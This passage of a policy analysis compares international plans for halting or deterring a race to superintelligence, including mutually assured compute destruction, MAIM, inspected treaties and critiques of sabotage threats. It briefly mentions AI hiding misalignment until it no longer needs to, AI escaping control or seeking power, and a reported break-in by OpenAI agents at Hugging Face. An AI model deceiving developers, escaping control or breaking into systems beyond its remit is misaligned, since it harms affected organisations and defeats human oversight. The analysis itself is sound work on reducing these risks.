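In interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explains why a deal needs a way to destroy compute. If two countries stop on the brink of an intelligence explosion but keep building data centres, and the deal breaks down years later, they can race with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. He wants a breakdown to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, so each must be able to destroy the compute the other has built since.

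One way to give each state power over the other's data centres is through the chips. American chips would work only as long as they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other's data centres without a physical attack by stopping its messages.

The data centres' location is a backup in case the owner has found a way around the messages. In the scenario, the two governments agree to put each side's new data centres in the foreign country where that side could least defend them from its rival. China builds in Canada, next to the United States, and America builds in Mongolia, next to China. In return, Canada and Mongolia get payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. Using third countries is meant to let either side destroy the other's compute without bloodshed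 or a world war. A missile strike on Virginia would be an attack on the American homeland. Shutting down or seizing an American-owned building in Mongolia would also be a grave act, but Washington would have less reason to respond with nuclear weapons.

Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, does not believe Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the reason is that the country is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think getting their consent would be an especially hard part of the plan if Canada were paid enough.

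Destroying a country's data centres would achieve little if it could quickly replace them. In the scenario, a country has robots that can build chip factories, which can supply new data centres. The two countries therefore also confine their chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the other can easily destroy. Davidson observes that by the late stages of the plan this would put most of the physical economy at risk. Each country stores some chips out of the other's reach, in amounts that match what it had before the deal. It would still have these chips if the deal collapsed.

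Most disputes should never get that far, because research is open and a government that dislikes what a foreign company is doing can raise it and ask for a ban. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than two governments that merely sign a treaty. His model is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs planned operations together continually even while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. It is much less clear how the officials would settle a dispute, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no real decision procedures.

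Suppose China nevertheless concludes that the United States is secretly running an intelligence explosion. It withholds the "continue" messages and moves to seize or destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States destroys whatever is left so that China can't capture working chips. It also moves against the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China destroys its own chips there for the same reason. Both countries do the same to the factories and robots in the zones. They end up as rivals with their old stocks of chips, and the United States has lost the compute it needed for the intelligence explosion.

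If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to cheat. The calculation for MAIM needs one change to fit this case. B is still the gain from a successful bid and s the chance that the other side stops it in time, but in place of the fixed cost C, the cheat now loses L if it is stopped. Cheating pays only if

(1 − s)B > sL.

If a state that cheats stands to lose as much as it might gain, a response that works half the time is enough to deter it, far below the 95 percent in the MAIM example. Mutually assured compute destruction raises the potential loss, L, by putting the cheat's whole AI industry at risk. The audits and "continue" messages are meant to raise s, the chance that the response works.

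But s also includes the chance that the other government responds at all, and Davidson thinks this is the plan's biggest weakness. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody fires, but here a government facing a cheat has to destroy the cheat's data centres, knowing that it will lose its own. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because the deal gives it more than half as much compute as the United States, and mutual destruction would return it to about a tenth as much. Davidson thinks the threat is stable only while both governments firmly believe that a fast intelligence explosion might end in AI taking over, and a new president might not share that belief. He suggests programming highly reliable AI to destroy the data centres without human approval once compute has grown large. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also remove any chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

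The plan would also become more complicated if it succeeded in spreading AI. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach, so neither power could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to rely on China to do its part, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could instead start an intelligence explosion together that the United States could not stop.

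### How it differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mowshowitz describes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM, and in both, states hold back because a rival could wreck their projects. Under MAIM, however, each government judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, and sabotage takes the place of an agreement. Under Plan A, sabotage enforces an existing agreement between the two governments on a ceiling, on where training may take place and on what companies must publish. A government accused of cheating would know which rule it had allegedly broken, and the accuser would have auditors' reports as well as its spies' findings.

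Under Plan A, each country also agrees to leave its data centres exposed, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to leave themselves open to each other's missiles. MAIM instead relies on companies in a hurry building large, exposed data centres, and its supporters can only hope that nobody finds a practical way to protect them. Friedman doubts that Plan A's arrangement would be stable, since an exposed and very valuable target might tempt someone to strike first.

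Under MAIM, a state might hope to set its rival back by sabotage and keep its own programme. Under Plan A, it expects to lose its own data centres too. That should discourage attacks on thin evidence, but it also discourages justified enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to give way eventually to an arrangement that both sides can verify, and they could see Plan A as one candidate. But the two governments would have to agree to it while threatening each other.

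### The plans the authors rejected

In the scenario, the 2028 presidential candidates argue over several strategies. The authors think each alternative to Plan A is worse or less likely to last.

The default is Plan D, in which American companies race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's main objection is loss of control, which he considers more likely than not under current conditions. He also thinks racing would be dangerous even if control worked perfectly. A chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to take over the United States, and China and Russia might fear that an American president would use such an army to overthrow their governments. In Plan C, called "Burn the Lead", the United States races but spends some of its lead over China on safety. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. An AI that had turned out badly might hide it until it no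 longer needed to, so developers could not count on finding and fixing their mistakes as they went. He expects them to have to stop and start again more than once.

Under Plan B, the United States would use sabotage to slow China without an agreement, giving its own developers time to be careful. The plan's advantage is that it does not need Beijing's consent, but most of Kokotajlo's objections to racing also apply to it. The best AI would still belong to a few American companies or the American government. China would have good reason to see the sabotage as part of a bid for dominance and could respond with sabotage of its own, so the time gained might be short. Plan A would provide about ten years if the agreement held, and China would have consented to the delay.

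Plan S would shut down the development of more capable AI everywhere. The authors say it might be better than Plan A, but they worry mainly that it would not last. The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons for decades under the START treaties, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran was in trouble within a few years. If a halt collapsed after a decade with alignment still unsolved, the race would start again, perhaps in worse political conditions. A halt would also give hidden projects time to catch up with the best legal AI. As chips and algorithms improved, a university's hardware might eventually be enough to build dangerous AI.

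According to the authors, the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how stable a US-China deal would be, and on whether building more capable AI early in the deal would make alignment easier or just add to the danger. Someone who expects the deal to last and distrusts the new AI should prefer Plan S, the full halt. The authors expect Plan S to collapse, quite plausibly within about ten years. But Friedman reports that their own analysis gives Plan A a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired over the same period, so it isn't reliably durable either. The better argument for Plan A is that ten years of work with expert-level AI might solve the problem that makes a collapse so dangerous, while a ten-year halt might not.

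The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. Friedman reports that individual authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance in the scenario, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

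Since publishing the scenario, he has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China, because Americans want AI regulation for their own reasons and a working domestic system would make a deal easier to get. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use about 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. He expects this to slow China as well, since Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

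## The case for inspected restraint with force as a last resort

Supporters of an inspected halt think the rivals share more interests than it seems. If a race to superintelligence would probably end badly even for the winner, each government has its own reasons to stay out. It mainly needs to know that the other is staying out too, which inspectors can help verify.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this argument from premises that advocates of racing already accept. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI before anyone else. Advocates of such a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is extremely dangerous if both assumptions are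 true, though they don't defend either one.

### Three dangers of a race

The first danger is war between great powers. A government that expects a rival's AI to overcome its nuclear deterrent may attack the rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without provoking a Chinese attack, and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security could help the United States pull ahead by stopping China from stealing its research, but it would also give China more reason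 to attack.

Their answer to the first possibility is too quick, because an American president might expect China to recognise the importance of superintelligence in a few years and hope to build it before then.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is worse and more likely if superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A state would probably gain such an advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. That speed would leave developers little time to replace safety methods that had stopped working. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous,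 and that these tests are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them.

Even if the state kept control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home, as Kokotajlo also fears. The United States might therefore lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect democracy. The public would have little chance to prevent this if the project was fast and secret.

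A racing state has to get past all three dangers. To illustrate with an invented number, an 80 percent chance of getting past each one would give it only about an even chance of getting past all three.

### When restraint is the better choice

Many advocates of racing see AI competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman see it as a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, in which a state races only if it expects its rival to race.

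Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race because it risks catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leading model, or sabotage the project. The table gives one state's payoffs in each version. Higher numbers are better, but the scales differ between columns.

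| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

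That low figure depends on the payoffs they put in the table. They rate being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. Valuing it at −30, as in the earlier Stag Hunt example, raises the figure to about 80 percent. They also rate racing alone far below joint restraint. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision the two payoffs are equal, so racing is never the worse choice, and it is better whenever the rival might race.

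Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need further reasons for restraint. They point out that a state's choice affects its rival's, since a country that starts racing may convince others that they have to race too. They also expect cooperation to bring other benefits, such as joint safety research. If these benefits raised the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back too.

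For a true trust dilemma, leaders have to believe that racing would be a mistake even if the rival were certain to hold back. Let *r* be the chance that racing alone ends in catastrophe, G the gain from winning and L the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with joint restraint. Racing alone is worse than joint restraint if

*r*L > (1 − *r*)G.

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the risk of catastrophe, *r*, has to be above 10 percent for a leader to prefer restraint to racing. A leader who puts the risk at 1 percent would race. Leaders may also disagree about what counts as a loss. For example, a leader who expects to control the superintelligence personally may not mind the concentration of power.

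Inspection can still help when leaders are less worried than this. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build the superintelligence. But if inspections could cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, it would be safer holding back.

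Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspectors could tell whether a state was building superintelligence. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. But they think superintelligence might be easier to control, since a project would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Leading companies use the same models to serve customers and to speed up AI research, so it is hard to distinguish commercial AI from a bid for superintelligence.

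### What one state can do alone

A state may be able to reassure its rival without a treaty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack while continuing to develop powerful AI. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if American AI made that easy, rather than building AI more slowly.

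Getting rivals to believe it is difficult. One way is through costly signals, such as a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken. But a penalty that looks large today may matter little to a country that dominates the world. An aggressive government could make the promise and break it after gaining a decisive advantage. A sincere government could also change its mind once it had that much power, or lose an election to a party with different aims.

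The United States could instead try to make such an attack difficult or impossible for itself. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI should behave, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. Some of the measures that might be most convincing depend on technology that does not exist yet.

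Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether the United States would use one to destroy other countries. Suppose the rival thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, given the ones before. It then sees a 12.5 percent chance of being destroyed. If American promises halved its estimate that the United States would use the advantage this way, the chance would fall to about 6 percent, which might be low enough to keep the rival from attacking. If the rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same promises would only lower the chance from 50 to 25 percent.

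Hendrycks and Khoja are too quick to dismiss promises of peaceful use. Even if Russia did not completely believe an American promise, it might become less willing to risk a nuclear war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace even when this reduced its ability to win a war, which is a partial precedent for such a promise.

Restraint of this kind only addresses what the United States might do with an AI it controls. If China expected the United States to lose control of the AI, American good intentions would not reassure China, which would probably have to see the United States stop developing it.

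### A draft agreement to halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt work toward superintelligence everywhere until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They work at MIRI and think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible and be the first members of its Executive Council.

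The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may run it without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may run it, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

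The upper limit is low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Even at their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the limit with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

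The treaty would also ban research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, so anyone could train it without approval. Plan A would make companies publish new algorithms, whereas this treaty tries to prevent anyone from discovering them.

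The draft treaty aims to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. If developers had already trained such an AI, the treaty would have to control how people used it as well as what developers trained, which would require more intrusive inspections. AI now does more of that research, so the treaty may need stricter rules than it did in November 2025.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would give up the benefits of more capable AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That lead is small, but the United States would also give up the chance to extend it with its much larger share of the world's compute.

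Inspections could also leak sensitive information. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. The staff would share what they learned about the run with both the American and Chinese governments. The rules would forbid inspectors from taking data away, but inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

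Governments might also abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. They acknowledge that there is not enough political will for the full treaty. They describe one possible path that starts with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs.

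### What happens to a suspected violator

Under the draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for an inspection. Once the Council agrees, the accused has 24 hours to let inspectors in. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

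Any party may also take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI facilities. The accuser does not have to prove what the violator intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the accuser should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

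The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. To leave the treaty, a country must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters. The others may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

These rules would be least useful in a dispute between the United States and China. Both sit on the Council, which acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the accuser would still have to decide on its own whether to attack, as it would under MAIM.

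China or the United States might also break its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. Iran and Iraq were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power might not accept the same treatment just because it had signed a treaty.

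### How much still depends on force

Scher and colleagues openly rely on force. They call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and describe the possible attacks so that states know what to expect if they cheat. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips. Those options would give the treaty many of Plan A's mechanisms for mutually assured compute destruction.

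Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on cooperation, but they want states to be able to enforce it. The penalty for cheating has to outweigh the gain, and if cheating could bring a decisive advantage, even small violations need severe penalties. They know of few concrete proposals for enforcement and offer economic sanctions as a starting point. But a government that expected to dominate the world might accept sanctions until it did.

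They think deterrence could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage were imminent. But they doubt it would last, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They don't know whether deterrence would make nuclear war more likely than racing would. They also worry that states would train AI to police and outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could encourage the AI to seek power.

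The warning that better cyber defences could leave MAIM dependent on missiles alone also applies to an inspected halt, which could end up in the same position if sanctions fail. Inspections would at least make mistakes less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing on the wrong data centre because its rival has started hiding its most advanced projects. Inspectors who had recently visited the site might correct the error.

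Katzke and Futerman rely on force the least. They doubt that a treaty would need a plan for military strikes, because once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough". But the prospect of war is still a threat of force, even if the treaty does not mention it. Without that threat, only the fear of losing control and the fear of concentrated power at home would discourage a state from racing alone, and some leaders may dismiss both.

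The less leaders fear superintelligence itself, the more an inspected halt has to rely on force. If Washington and Beijing both believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would need force mainly against other countries, and they could use it together. If only one of them believed this, it would have to deter the other with a threat of sabotage as credible as the one MAIM requires.

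## The case that sabotage threats would not deter and could start a war

Many critics of MAIM doubt that one nuclear power could credibly threaten to sabotage another's AI. Some also think that trying to make the threat credible could start the war it is meant to prevent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask whether states would behave as MAIM predicts, leaving aside whether they should. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) share many of their doubts and are especially worried about war.

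### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI sabotage lacks four of them and might lack the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A launch | No obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable |
| Visible warning | The victim sees missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its danger |
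| Known attacker | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Response survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response works | Very likely | Unproven |
| Weapons stay under control | Very likely | AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what an attack would bring | Governments have not adopted MAIM's rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions, and that MAIM relies on stopping a project, not on retaliation.

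This answers the points about surviving a first strike and, in part, about knowing the attacker. But a state that acts first needs a clear trigger and good warning even more than one that retaliates. After a nuclear attack, a government at least knows that the attack has happened, whereas a government that wants to stop a superintelligence has to predict what a rival's software will be able to do.

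Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He thinks peace lasted because neither superpower could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep rival states permanently ready to strike first.

### No clear line

A state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. Suppose AI does 30 percent of the research at a rival's leading company one year, 50 percent the next and 70 percent the year after. A government that tolerated 70 percent would struggle to explain why 75 percent justified an attack.

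MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. AI makes all three conditions difficult to meet. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody trained it for that purpose. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from outside, when even the developers can't reliably predict them before training and can add to them afterward.

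Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. They accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) is too vague a threshold to show a rival what to avoid, but they think a somewhat vague line can still deter. An example from IAPS supports them. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone or jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Vagueness is riskier with AI, though, because a state that reached superintelligence while testing the line would no longer have to worry about it.

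Hendrycks and Khoja also say that better transparency would let states enforce earlier lines, which would give them more time to respond. MIRI thinks the original proposal for getting that transparency is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid the problem by threatening targets that are easier to identify, such as ones unrelated to dangerous AI. But the rival would have good reason to resist this as blackmail, and any information it gave under pressure would need careful checking.

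MIRI would rather draw the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A government could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, though drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits. So Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for a version of MAIM that includes inspections, but not for the minimal version that needs no treaty.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

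The United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project, even without firing a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter China from attacking American data centres, which would make China's threat to sabotage them hard to believe.

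The historical record also offers little support for MAIM. Iraq and Iran, the usual precedents, had no nuclear weapons, and nobody used force to stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit that many, but it would still be attacking a nuclear power.

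A government would also have to be very confident that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might happily let the United States build superintelligence first, steal what it could, and try to make better use of the technology. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to copy.

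A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft might make it harder for either state to dominate the other. But it would not slow AI development, and it would leave two states with a dangerous model instead of one.

Hendrycks and Khoja think national security officials will take the danger seriously. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals, and cyber forces prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect ideas about acceptable behaviour to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance fits that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence.

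Supporters of the plan are probably right that states will prepare for sabotage, but preparing for it is much easier than carrying it out against a nuclear power. Governments came to accept mutual assured destruction after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had built large arsenals. They might see no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers until it was too late to act. Even if sabotage is legitimate self-defence, the victim may retaliate.

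A threat of milder sabotage would be easier to believe, but MIRI objects that a delay would be a minor setback for a state that hoped to dominate the world. Threatening targets beyond the AI project would carry a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, later estimated the chances of MAIM's three premises for IAPS:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
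|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole sequence happens. They are one researcher's judgement and could change with American policy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. If this strategy lowered each of the last two estimates to 40 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent. Wildeford and Delaney call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

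A 25 percent chance is too low for anyone to rely on MAIM to prevent a race, but high enough that a government planning to race should worry about it.

### Striking first on uncertain evidence

Even a determined government might never find a good moment to attack. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project would end in the government's subjugation if nobody stopped it, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack would start a major war. If D is the harm from subjugation and W the harm from the war, attacking is worthwhile only if

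*sp*D > *w*W.

If the government thinks subjugation and war would be equally bad, *sp* has to be greater than *w*. The danger becomes clearer as the project advances, but the time left to stop it gets shorter. Some invented numbers show the difficulty:

| Stage of the project | Danger if left alone (*p*) | Chance an attack works (*s*) | Risk removed by attacking (*sp*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90% | 9% |
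| Middle | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9% |

An attack is never worthwhile if it has a 20 percent chance of starting a war. If the chance is 10 percent, the government should attack only in the middle stage, and it would have to recognise that stage from incomplete and possibly misleading evidence.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose that 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that a country's spies flag 90 percent of those bids but also 10 percent of the ordinary projects. For every 100 projects, they would flag an average of 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

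In their commentary, Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller feared that each state would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr recounts that they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the threat of sabotage could encourage a state to develop AI faster, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, and that states would face them even without MAIM. They expect known escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections to make a panicked attack less likely. This is a fair reply to the view that rivals would be calm without MAIM, but it does not show that MAIM is safer than other ways of managing their fear.

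Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch China's progress closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. It would also disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks, so that nobody could expect to cripple the country by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem and draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

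The choice between these strategies and MAIM depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce many of its practical benefits. If so, one state may never come close to subjugating the rest. But if an intelligence explosion took only months, as Hendrycks and Khoja think possible, well-protected data centres would mostly help the leader finish building superintelligence, and a frightened rival might see all-out war as its only option.

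Mazarr acknowledges that leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the facts and that a single profound threshold could change the situation. His strategy is better suited to gradual progress and would do little to slow AI if progress became sudden.

### Preparations, accidents and other states

A state that wants to sabotage a project at short notice has to prepare in advance, and its preparations may look like the start of a war. If China found that American agencies had secretly gained access to its AI data centres, it would not know whether they meant to spy, to stop a future bid for dominance, or to disable Chinese computers during a war over Taiwan. IAPS notes that AI infrastructure is closely integrated with economic and military power, so an attack meant to be limited may look more serious. Mueller observes that a state could protect its own AI by destroying a rival's means of attack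 before the rival used them. China might therefore respond to the preparations with a preventive attack.

Announcing the escalation ladder beforehand, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, would do little to help with secret preparations, because a government that reveals its access to a rival's computers will probably lose that access.

A government might also mistake an accident for sabotage by its rival, for example if a fire or software fault ruined a major training run during a crisis. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, or carry out an attack without any clear operator. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another technology company. If they had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might have found it hard to believe that the American government was not involved.

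Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can discourage an AI project even if nobody knows who carried it out. But a government that wants to retaliate needs to know who was responsible, and if it guesses wrong it may attack a state that did nothing. Mueller finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. But a false alarm would be most dangerous if leaders already thought that fighting now was better than fighting later, and under MAIM, leaders are expected to think this when a rival is close to superintelligence.

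More states would mean more chances for a mistake. If each state could misread every other, there would be two possible false alarms between two states and 20 among five. If each false alarm had an independent 1 percent chance of causing an attack in a given year, the risk of an attack that year would be about 2 percent with two states and about 18 percent with five.

Russia could be especially difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. IAPS thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that motive, and might strengthen it if Russian leaders expected the two to dominate AI together. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend shared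 inspections and talks among several countries, which could help, but every additional state would have to accept the limits and believe the others' signals.

### Could faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a faster race could reduce the risk of war if rivals could see each other's progress. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and how they would respond to pressure. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to make a serious mistake. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

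Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. For example, it could predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect other countries. Governments and companies could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing and comparing the predictions. Even partial agreement about an action's likely results might make diplomacy easier.

Her argument assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can see roughly how much compute their rivals use and how well their rivals' models perform, but not everything about how the models work. She admits that this creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a state that shares information may lose out to one that keeps secrets. She also warns that AI might reinforce leaders' existing mistakes or give false answers that contribute to a crisis.

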